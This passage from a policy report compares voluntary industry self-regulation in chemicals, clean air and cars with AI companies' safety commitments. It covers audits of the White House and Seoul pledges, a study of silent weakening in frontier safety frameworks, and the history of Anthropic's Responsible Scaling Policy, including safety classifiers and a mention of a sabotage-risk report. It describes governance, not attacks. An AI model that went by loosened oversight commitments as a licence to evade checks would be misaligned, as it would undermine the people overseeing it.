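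Data on the American chemical industry avoid this problem, because the government collected pollution figures from companies whether or not they had promised anything. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%, partly because of the Union Carbide accident in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. The industry's trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded by launching Responsible Care in October 1989. Every member had to adopt the programme's ten principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices.

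The codes specified what companies had to organise but not the results they had to achieve. A company had to reduce its waste continually, for example, but could choose the amount, so in principle a scheme to save office paper would do. Members graded their own progress. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

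King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They used the reports on toxic chemical releases that American factories have had to file with the Environmental Protection Agency since 1987. Their data covered 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the companies belonged to the programme in 1990, but they were large and owned about a third of the facilities.

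A pound of one chemical can be far more dangerous than a pound of another, so King and Lenox weighted each by its toxicity. For a facility that released e pounds of chemical c, total emissions were

E = Σ w_c · e_c,

where the weight w_c is one divided by the quantity that triggers an emergency report after a spill. That quantity is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol.

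Large plants also pollute more than small ones, and some products are dirtier to make. For each branch of the industry in each year, King and Lenox therefore estimated the emissions to expect from a plant with s employees,

E* = α + β₁s + β₂s²,

and scored each plant by how far its actual emissions lay above or below that figure. A company's score was the average for its plants, weighted by size, and it improved if the score fell from one year to the next.

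Companies in the programme tended to be bigger, better known and more focused on chemicals than those outside it. They also polluted more than other companies of their size in the same branch. King and Lenox had expected this because, if outsiders cannot tell good members from bad ones, poor performers gain the most from membership by hiding behind the group's reputation.

The members then improved more slowly than the companies outside. Members had looked dirtier at the start, and dirtier companies generally improved faster, perhaps because they still had cheap reductions to make, so this difference should have given members an advantage. Less visible forms of self-selection are harder to rule out. For example, members may have reported their emissions more carefully and looked dirtier in 1990 as a result.

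To account for such hidden differences, King and Lenox ran a second analysis that compared each company only with itself before and after it joined or left. The gap between members and others was no longer statistically significant. This test has little power, because most members joined at the start and only about 30 companies were added to the membership over the next six years. The study is therefore good evidence that the programme did not speed up improvement, but weaker evidence that the programme slowed it down.

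After 1990, non-members began improving faster, while members improved at about the same rate as before. Without this comparison, the programme would have looked like a success, because the industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the ten years and any member could have truthfully said that pollution had fallen sharply since it signed. To explain the non-members' faster improvement, King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn the attention of campaigners and customers to the companies outside it. Congress also tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990, which may have affected the two groups differently.

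The Duke Chronicle, a university newspaper, reported the industry's response to the research in *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). A representative said the association had replaced its codes with a modern management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside checks. The representative did not dispute the findings for 1987 to 1996, and in effect conceded one of the main criticisms, that nobody independent had verified what members did.

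### Watching companies and threatening them

King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear companies inspect one another's plants. Joseph Rees, who studied the institute, concluded that it had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. A government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, backed the institute. The institute twice passed its assessment of a plant to the commission, which ordered a shutdown in one case. The nuclear industry was also small, and regulation limited price competition, so a company that spent money on safety had less to fear from rivals that did not. From this comparison, King and Lenox hypothesize that self-regulation needs penalties imposed by informed outsiders.

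*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) followed American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003, some of which had committed to finding and reporting their own violations. Those that had committed were more likely to follow through if regulators were closely watching them and their competitors, and less likely if they had made the commitment under an explicit threat of sanctions.

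The second result seems to contradict King and Lenox, but the theory of promises offers an explanation. A company under threat can sign to make the threat go away, and the pressure eases once it has signed, whereas close inspection continues after the signature. The finding is also not an argument against penalties in general. *Virtue or Else*, Ruvinsky's magazine account of the research, quotes another scholar, Salzman, as saying that plenty of data link "big sticks" to better compliance. Short thinks activists can provide some of the scrutiny where inspectors are few.

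Plants with a poor record of obeying the law were significantly less likely to keep their commitments. This is discouraging because dirtier companies were also more likely to join Responsible Care, so the companies with the most to improve may be keen to sign but unlikely to deliver. Selection also limits the study, since inspectors decide which plants to visit, and managers who volunteer to report violations may have cared about them already. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

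### The European carmakers' target

When a whole industry makes a promise, there are no non-participating companies to compare it with, but its results can be compared with a numerical target. In July 1998 the European Automobile Manufacturers Association promised that the average new car its members sold in the European Union would emit 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre by 2008. The 1995 average was about 186 grams. The European Commission held off proposing a law but warned that it would propose one if the industry fell behind. Japanese and Korean manufacturers made similar promises for 2009.

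In February 2007 the Commission concluded that the industry would miss the target and that it would have to legislate. New cars averaged about 154 grams in 2008, so manufacturers had achieved about 32 grams of the promised 46-gram cut, or 70%.

A target makes it easy to tell whether a company kept its promise, but not how much difference the promise made. Nobody can observe what European carmakers would have sold in 2008 if they had promised nothing. Drivers were switching to diesel cars, which emit less carbon dioxide per kilometre, and high fuel taxes gave them a reason to buy economical models anyway. But they were also buying heavier cars, so emissions might have fallen less without the promise.

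The promise was weak partly because the 140 grams was an average for the whole association, and no manufacturer had its own share to meet. A company that sold heavy, profitable cars could leave the effort to makers of small ones, as Olson's theory of large groups would predict.

The law that replaced the promise in April 2009 gave each manufacturer its own target, adjusted for the weight of its cars. The targets were set to bring the average to 130 grams, with full compliance due in 2015. A company that missed its target owed, for every car it sold, €5 for the first gram over, €15 for the second, €25 for the third and €95 for each further gram. For a manufacturer five grams over, the penalty came to

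€5 + €15 + €25 + €95 + €95 = €235 per car,

or €235 million on a million cars.

By 2015 the official average had fallen to about 120 grams, well below the target. Emissions had dropped by about 2.5 grams a year under the voluntary promise and by nearly 5 grams a year after it. This is the most favourable evidence here for replacing a promise with a penalty, but the official figures overstate the gain because they came from laboratory tests. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, estimated that cars on the road emitted about 9% more than the test results in 2001 and about 42% more in 2015. At the 2015 rate, a car rated at 120 grams emitted about 170 on the road. Some of the improvement was therefore evasion by manufacturers who had learned to tune cars for the test. The European Union began replacing the test in 2017, nineteen years after the carmakers made their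 promise.

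## Audits and text comparisons of AI commitments

The European carmakers had promised to meet a numerical emissions target, so in 2008 anyone with the emissions data could see that they had missed it. AI developers have mostly promised to act in certain ways, using verbs such as "invest", "share" and "prioritise", so researchers have had to devise their own measures. Two studies scored what companies had published by a given date. A third compared successive versions of the same documents, which can show whether a company has weakened a promise since making it.

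### What the companies promised

On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the White House. They would test their systems before release, share information about risks, help outsiders report vulnerabilities, and protect the weights of unreleased models, the numbers that make up a trained model and would let a thief run it. They would also develop ways to identify AI-generated content, report publicly on what their systems can and cannot do, research risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change (fact sheet in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024.

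Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, note that the companies intended to follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. The government did not formally offer to delay regulation in return, because the White House fact sheet on the commitments also announced an executive order and a plan to pursue legislation. An Associated Press report published by PBS the same day, *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), pointed out that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

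Sixteen companies made a more specific set of promises at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. Each would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. Each company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below the thresholds, according to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The companies kept the right to change their approach but promised to explain any change publicly, "including their reasons".

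Four more companies joined later, and twelve of the twenty published frameworks. Two others, IBM and Samsung, published similar documents, according to METR (2025), a group that evaluates AI models. The remaining six failed to keep a promise that required them only to publish a document. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) list them in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* as 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.

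The Seoul summit was only partly responsible for the twelve frameworks. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collects every public version of them, and according to its dates, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs before the summit. Seven of the other nine appeared in February 2025, the month of the French summit, so the deadline probably helped.

### Whether companies can show that they kept their word

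Wang and colleagues turned the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the original text. The promise to protect model weights, for example, became three indicators covering cybersecurity practices, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on staff access. Two of the researchers independently scored all 16 companies on every indicator, using only what each company had itself published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest. A company's result is the share of the 30 indicators it met, so OpenAI, which met 25, scored 83.3%.

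The companies scored 53.3% on average. Apple scored lowest, at 13.3%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven scored zero. The study's summary gives the average for this commitment as 17%, but its results section gives 22.9%. Only 17% fits the other results, because none of the remaining five companies scored above two-thirds, so the average can't exceed 20.8%. The next weakest area was rewarding outsiders who report flaws, at 34.4%.

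A zero means that the researchers found no published evidence, so it does not prove that a company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and companies have good reasons not to describe their security in detail. Still, for each indicator on weight security, at least one company published enough to meet it, so the need for secrecy does not fully excuse a zero. It does not excuse the low scores on reporting flaws at all, because a reward for reporting flaws only works if people know about it.

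Some of the high scores are also doubtful. The commitment on identifying AI-generated content had the best average, 92.2%, partly because companies that make no images or audio received full marks for it. The average among the eight companies that do was 83.9%. Vague wording raised other scores. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

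The seven original signatories averaged 69.0%, and the eight that signed in September 2023 averaged 44.6%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business already matched the commitments better. If so, the scores partly reflect which companies signed early, a problem that also affected the research on Responsible Care. King and Lenox could compare that program's members with non-members and with the members' own past, but Wang and colleagues scored only signatories, and only once. Their study cannot show whether the White House commitments changed any company's behavior, or whether companies later did less.

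### What the frameworks commit a company to do

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation specialising in AI risk management, scored the twelve safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria derived from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They grouped the criteria under identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. Each framework received between 0 and 100% on each criterion, and a firm "we will" scored higher than "we may consider".

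Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%. These scores look very poor partly because they are measured against a standard that older industries took decades to reach. A fairer benchmark is a framework that combines the best score any company achieved on each criterion, which would reach 54%, three times the median. For instance, G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, was the only one with a dedicated management committee on risk, and NVIDIA, which promised regular safety drills, scored highest on procedures for escalating problems. SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework. Smaller developers may also find it easier to publish ambitious promises because their models are less likely to trigger them.

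None of the twelve companies promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference, and most promises to pause were discretionary, with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate". Such discretionary promises are hard to break and leave little to weaken. Companies with firmer frameworks have more commitments that a revision could weaken, so a count of weakened promises can make them look worse than companies that never promised much.

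xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were working, and both loosened promises without a clear justification. xAI's draft of February 2025 committed it to having outside experts test its safeguards. By August this had become a statement that it "may" give such experts unredacted versions of its publications. The draft said xAI would notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases, and the August version said that it may. The draft's specific capability thresholds also disappeared. Grok 4, a model that xAI had released in July, had already exceeded them in tests of hacking ability.

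Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". It also allowed the company to weigh how much risk a model adds beyond what competitors' models already pose. The commitment in version 2.0 to update a model's safety argument after further testing became an option to do so "if deemed necessary".

Stelling and colleagues do not accuse either company of bad faith. A company may find that its first promise was badly designed, and xAI's first text was only a draft. Without a list of changes and reasons, however, outsiders cannot tell whether a company is correcting a promise or retreating from it. Stelling and colleagues contrast both companies with Anthropic, which explained at length why it removed its unilateral pause commitment in February 2026.

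### Following each promise from one version to the next

Zhu found that seven developers had revised their AI commitments 19 times in total, and traced the changes commitment by commitment in 12 of those revisions. Anthropic had published a redline, a copy of the document with every change marked, for five of the seven revisions Zhu omitted.

For each revision, Zhu searched the new version for every commitment in the old one, then looked for new commitments that had no predecessor. This produced 710 instances. A change counted as material if it altered a commitment's scope, its trigger, who acts, the strength of the obligation, what the company discloses or what follows from a result. Replacing "will" with "may" is therefore material, but renumbering a section is not. A commitment could also move to another company document.

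| Revision | Commitments in old version | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added | Changes not identified (strict) | Changes not identified (lenient) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 73 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 69 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | 41 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 33 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
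| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 39 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 49 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 1 to February 2026 | 40 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 17 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |
| xAI, four revisions together | 175 | 43 | 23 | 22 | No account | No account |

The old versions contained 536 commitments. Of these, 230 (about 43%) became weaker, disappeared or moved elsewhere, about 14% became stronger, and about 43% did not change materially. The 230 make up 75% of the 306 commitments that changed materially.

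The 75% figure also excludes the 173 new commitments. If each of those counts as a gain for the public, loosening accounts for about 48% of all material changes. Neither figure measures how much protection the public lost, because a promise to halt training counts the same as a promise to review a document every six months. Zhu also classed a commitment as weakened if it became looser in one respect and stricter in another. Without those 54 mixed cases, the share that loosened falls from 75% to 70%.

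Meta is one of the exceptions. It weakened, removed or moved 11 of the 24 commitments it changed, and added 57. But one of the 11 was important. Meta had said it would not release a model that reached its "high" risk threshold, and now says it will deploy such a model if its safeguards reduce the risk enough. Google DeepMind's revision from 3.0 to 3.1 strengthened ten commitments and loosened six. xAI's December 2025 revision loosened only one of the four it changed.

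Several revisions removed numbers, the parts that outsiders could most easily check. Google DeepMind had set one threshold at AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates", but the revised text refers only to "historical rates". xAI had promised to keep its models' dishonesty rate below one in two on a standard test, then replaced this with a general criterion in June 2026. Naver dropped its rule to re-evaluate a system whose performance had risen sixfold.

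### How much of the change the companies disclosed

Zhu then read what each developer had published about its revision, such as a changelog or an announcement, and asked whether a reader of that account alone would learn that a commitment had changed, and in which direction. If so, the change was announced. If the account named only the commitment or its type, without the direction or substance, the change was partly announced. Otherwise it was silent. Zhu calls the share that a reader could not identify the silent revision rate, and calculates it in two ways:

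strict rate = (silent + partly announced) / all material changes

lenient rate = silent / all material changes

Anthropic made 86 material changes between versions 2.2 and 3.0. It announced 28, partly announced 31 and did not announce 27. The unannounced changes are 31% of the total (the lenient rate), or 67% if partly announced changes are included (the strict rate).

The announced changes included the end of Anthropic's unilateral pause commitment. Another change was only partly announced. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to assess a model comprehensively after a fourfold rise in effective computing power or six months of further refinement. The company announced a new schedule of risk reports but did not mention that it had removed the fourfold trigger. The unannounced changes included the removal of a promise to maintain a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, although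 Anthropic's account of the revision ran to more than 14,000 words.

Across the eight revisions for which developers published an account of the changes, they failed to identify 252 of 392 material changes (64%) by the strict standard and 118 (30%) by the lenient one. These figures exclude xAI, which published no account of any of its four revisions. If all of xAI's changes count as unidentified, the rates rise to about 71% and 43%. xAI signed the Seoul commitments, and publishing a new framework without any explanation does not meet the promise to give reasons. The other developers have a better defence, because the Seoul text asks for openness and reasons but not a list of every change.

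Company changelogs can omit that a commitment has been weakened. Microsoft had promised to discuss possible improvements to its framework every six months, then changed this to at least every twelve. In its changelog, it accurately described this as adjusting the schedule "to align with regulatory obligations", but did not say that reviews would become less frequent. OpenAI listed twelve items in its changelog, but did not mention that its promise to keep enabling external research and government access had become discretionary.

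Under the strict standard, companies did not identify 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings. The gap could mean that companies prefer to publicise good news, although Zhu does not infer intent. Under the lenient standard, the figures are 33% and 30%, a difference that chance could easily explain. Companies therefore usually mentioned the subject of a weakened promise but were less likely to say that it had become weaker. The most lopsided case was Google DeepMind's revision to 3.1, which strengthened ten commitments and weakened six. The company's account of the revision identified eight of the strengthened commitments and none of the weakened ones.

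Longer accounts did little to help readers. Accounts with more separate items tended to identify more of the changes, but eight revisions are too few to be sure. A redline mostly solves this problem because it marks every edit, though it does not show which edits matter or whether they loosen a promise. Zhu found that the redline of Anthropic's revision from 3.0 to 3.1 showed all five material changes, while the company's prose accounts did not identify two of them. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its revisions, but not for its largest, the one to 3.0.

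Some edits came without a new version number. In March 2025, Meta replaced version 1.1 of its framework with an edited text that was still labeled version 1.1. The February text covered models that "match or" exceed the most advanced ones, and the replacement narrowed the commitment by omitting the words "match or".

### Reasons for caution

Claude, Anthropic's model, did the first pass of coding on the 710 instances, and Zhu decided the doubtful cases. Claude models also did every repeat of the coding, so no person other than Zhu coded the texts independently. Anthropic is one of the companies under study, which is awkward, although its rates are not unusually low.

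The repeat coders agreed well on whether a commitment had changed and in which direction, but less on whether the company had announced the change. On a sample of 33 changes, two other Claude models each matched Zhu's three-way classification about 76% of the time. After correcting for chance, that agreement is below the usual threshold for even tentative conclusions. Most disagreements were over whether a change was announced or only partly announced. After Zhu re-examined disputed cases, the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. The strict rate is therefore steadier, but it drops to 49% when whole sections are counted instead of single commitments.

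Zhu's statistical test for the gap between weakenings and strengthenings treats each change as independent, but changes in the same revision are not independent, because the same people wrote them and the same account describes them. The evidence for the gap is therefore weaker than the test suggests. The gap appears in seven of the eight revisions, but some of those contain only two or four strengthenings.

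Nobody has made the same count for other industries, so we can't tell whether AI developers revise their promises more quietly than, say, banks or chemical companies. The figures also cover an unusual few years, when most developers were rewriting their first attempt at a new kind of document. And they don't measure erosion directly, which would require judging whether a company's additions, or the reasons it gave, made up for what it loosened.

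A company's published commitments and its practices can also change independently. Stelling and colleagues point out that a developer might simplify its public framework while improving its internal procedures. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report test results, although its framework committed it to sharing such results. Comparing versions of a framework cannot detect such a breach, because the wording need not change.

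Outsiders could see that the model card was missing. A breach inside a company, such as a shortened test, is much harder to detect without an auditor who has access, and few frameworks provide for one. Among the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored, G42's included a commitment to a yearly external audit of compliance. In version 2.2 of its framework, Anthropic promised an outside review about once a year, covering only whether the company had followed its procedures, not whether the procedures had worked.

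## Case histories of AI companies' conditional pledges

Comparing versions of a safety framework shows that a promise changed but seldom why, so the reasons have to come from what companies, their staff and their critics wrote at the time. That record is fullest for Anthropic, which published the first framework in 2023. In it, Anthropic promised to pause under stated conditions, but it withdrew that promise in February 2026. OpenAI and Google also loosened or dropped well-known pledges. Yet in the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each held back the training of their most capable models for a time, although no earlier pledge clearly obliged them to.

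### The original argument for if-then commitments

In 2023, Holden Karnofsky worked with METR on the first proposals for conditional pledges by AI companies. He made the general case for them in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. An if-then commitment pairs a capability with a precaution. In one of his examples, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer must ensure consumers cannot easily get that help from it. If the precaution is not ready in time, the developer delays the model.

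People who disagree about when dangerous models will arrive can still agree on how to respond if they do. A company that expects them in thirty years gives up almost nothing by signing a conditional pledge, while one that expects them in three has a reason to start work on the safeguards. Karnofsky also hoped that governments would later turn the practices that worked into law.

He saw that careful companies might keep such promises while careless ones rushed ahead, and suggested an escape clause for that case. METR had already drafted one. It let a company continue development if it judged the risk from its rivals unacceptable, but the company had to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was using the clause and that its own development was no longer safe. Few companies would want to say that about their own product, so the disclosure requirement was a reasonable safeguard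 against casual use.

### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 covered the models available at the time, and ASL-3 covered models that could help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined and planned to define them later. It promised to stop scaling up its models, or to hold back their release, if it became able to build models before it could meet the safeguards they required.

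The second version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) made it easier for the company to loosen its restrictions. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, traces the change through the policy's footnotes. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor being close to causing a global catastrophe. From October 2024 it could do so if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said that if it then lowered its own safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate.

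Anthropic also relaxed smaller limits. Its update log (2026) records that in the policy's first year the company finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, saying the shorter one had led to rushed work. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below. On 14 May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop, and the same month it put ASL-3 into force for Claude Opus 4. On the eve of that model's release, a post titled *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum.

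Anthropic explained the May change by saying that the danger at that level came from large numbers of people misusing the model, and that theft by an employee would hardly affect it. That may be right, but the timing still fits the theoretical prediction that a company will soften a condition shortly before it becomes burdensome.

However, Anthropic kept its central ASL-3 promise. When it could no longer show that its new model was below the threshold, it applied the safeguards without waiting for proof that the model was above it. The safeguards include classifiers, which are separate programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block help with weapons. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work on the policy, describes the effort this took across the company. Engineers had to build the classifiers into every product,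 staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers blocked, and partners who sold access to the models had to run the same checks. He believes Anthropic would not have done all this without the policy, though he is unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong and is among Anthropic's most persistent critics, thinks the filters would delay a serious attacker by only about ten hours, though he says he has given the question perhaps five hours' thought. He questions whether the precaution works, but judging by the record, Anthropic did take it as promised.

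### What version 3.0 removed and what replaced it

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, drops the company's commitment to pause unilaterally. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The first group includes keeping the ASL-3 safeguards. Only the second includes security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves and the general demand that developers make a strong argument that their models will not cause a catastrophe.

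Williams and Freund point out that this reverses the starting point. Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards and could loosen them if its competitors fell short. Now it starts from looser ones and will tighten them if its competitors tighten theirs, or if it is clearly ahead. The burden of acting therefore now falls on whoever wants stricter safeguards.

In return, Anthropic added, among other things, a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a published list of nonbinding goals on which it will grade itself. It says it will try not to lower a goal merely because it has failed to reach it. It also added a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks, in which it explains why it thinks the benefits justify going ahead. If that reasoning relies heavily on the argument that rivals are just as dangerous, the report must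 be approved by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders with a say over the board.

Anthropic must submit a report to outside review only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has redacted so much that an outsider could not judge its conclusions. A highly capable model is one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into a single year. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company and may publish criticism of it. In February, none of Anthropic's models met that definition, although the company had begun trial reviews.

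The remaining promises to delay depend on the competition.

| Situation, as Anthropic judges it | What Anthropic promises | Does it promise to delay? |
|---|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor soon will | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model can make that strong argument | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it does |
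| One competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it | No |
| A close competitor has weak safeguards | Nothing specific to this case | No |

The first three rows come from Anthropic's appendix, and the fourth is inferred from what they omit. The fourth row is also the situation Anthropic gives as its reason for rewriting the policy, so its promises to delay do not cover the case it considers likely. In the first two rows, Anthropic has to wait only if it has clear or strong evidence about its rivals' unreleased models. Karnofsky concedes that such evidence is very hard to get and regards these clauses mainly as a signal of intentions.

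Three updates followed within about three months. Version 3.1, on 2 April, states that the company remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, which it says was already true. It also says that the ambiguous term "highly capable" refers to doubling the overall pace of AI progress, not researchers' productivity. Anthropic called this a clarification, but productivity would probably double first, so this reading postpones the obligations. Version 3.2, on 29 April, tightened the policy by letting the Trust request an outside review, requiring its approval of the reviewers and giving it regular briefings. Version 3.3, on 26 May, redefined the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons and changed how the company updates its reports on individual models.

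### Why Anthropic says it changed

Anthropic (2026), announcing version 3.0, credited the old policy with the ASL-3 safeguards and with prompting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar frameworks within months. But the policy's thresholds had proved much vaguer than the company expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that they were safe, but the tests were too weak to prove that they were dangerous. A long laboratory trial did not settle the question either, because more powerful models had been released by the time it ended. A company that paused on such evidence would have had trouble persuading others to follow.

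Meanwhile, the political climate had turned against regulation, and the safeguards for the higher levels might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cites a report by the RAND Corporation, which judged that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic chose to say that it could not make the promise rather than define the higher levels so loosely that it would have met them easily. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

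Karnofsky adds that if Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have to stop or slow down, possibly for years. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable judgement, but he expected the pressure to grow as models improved. The argument would apply to any automatic trigger. If the party that decides whether a system is dangerous also bears the penalty for finding danger, a heavier penalty makes its decision less trustworthy.

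That argument is sound, though it supports more than one remedy. Anthropic could have kept the consequence and let someone else make the finding. Karnofsky answers that outside review was untested and that suitable reviewers without ties to the company were hard to find. He also doubts that a pause would do any good. He thinks that in the politics of early 2026 it would have made Anthropic look deluded and helped its rivals raise money and recruit.

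Williams and Freund at first disliked Anthropic's decision to drop its commitment to pause, but came to mildly favour it. They think dropping it openly was better than the two alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the commitment and paused, but then it would have fallen behind. Or it could have kept the commitment and used the escape clause when the time came, which would have rewarded it for arguing that its own contribution to the risk was small. Williams and Freund were also less troubled than others because they had never thought a pause likely.

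However, they expect that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because a report that admits the danger will draw much less attention than a broken promise to pause. Other companies may loosen their own frameworks without adding anything. If the obstacle is that no company can act alone, Anthropic should, by its own reasoning, push harder for regulation than it had. They also suggest promises that Anthropic could have kept on its own, such as a minimum number of staff for the Roadmap's goals or a board vote before it releases models above a certain capability.

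### Did Anthropic break a promise?

The charge rests first on what Anthropic's staff told people. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Habryka writes that employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company "to a mast", as Odysseus had his crew bind him, and that he should hold the company to the thresholds. When a critic complained that the first version did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher there, replied that the conditions were very clear and that the critic must not have read the document.

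Mowshowitz (2026), a writer on AI, argues in the critique *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic benefited from this impression and let it stand. The critique quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, who says the impression helped Anthropic dismiss its critics, recruit people worried about safety, and argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more willing to consider strict rules. If that is right, legislators and employees had already given Anthropic what the promise was meant to obtain by the time the company withdrew it.

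Anthropic also did not use its escape clause, which applied when a competitor reached a threshold without equivalent safeguards and required Anthropic to acknowledge the danger. Version 3.0 of its policy justifies the change by describing a future in which a careful developer stops while careless ones continue, but says this "has not yet arisen". Anthropic therefore removed the commitment before the condition for suspending it had occurred, and never had to acknowledge the danger as the clause required. On 10 February, two weeks before Version 3.0, it had reported that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold for automating a junior researcher's work, but that ruling this out was becoming difficult and subjective. Version 3.0 abolished that threshold and kept only the higher one. Crossing the lower threshold would have required a written case that the risks were under control, not an immediate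 pause, and Anthropic did publish a report on sabotage risks from Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic's defenders reply that the policy always allowed amendment and that the company called it a living document from the start. Hubinger says he was answering a question about where the lines were and never claimed they could not move. Karnofsky wrote about escape clauses in 2024, two years before he needed one, and Habryka agrees that he has been consistent. Karnofsky also says he has seen few specific accounts of who promised what to whom, but he accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression of a binding promise. Drake Thomas, another employee, says much of the 2023 text and many staff statements made the policy sound far more ironclad than it was, which "merits criticism".

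The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. Habryka thinks that the old policy was unworkable, that Anthropic should never have published it, and that dropping it was right. He objects to the idea that a company can make a promise, collect the benefits, and owe nothing when it changes its mind. Karnofsky wants people to judge each revision by whether the new policy is better, without a presumption against loosening. Under that standard, a commitment would bind a company no more than a statement of its current opinion, and it is hard to see why anyone should have given Anthropic credit for making one in 2023.

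Anthropic probably did not break the policy's wording, because it had kept the power to amend it, much as Moderna could withdraw its patent pledge. But it did break the promise as its own staff had explained it to people who relied on them. In the terms used for other bargains, the change is a weakening for which the public received partial compensation. That compensation is the Risk Reports, which Anthropic issued in February and August and which describe internal models that outsiders would otherwise know little about. But the reports do not restrain the company, and nobody outside it agreed to the exchange.

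### OpenAI's computing power and Google's weapons pledge

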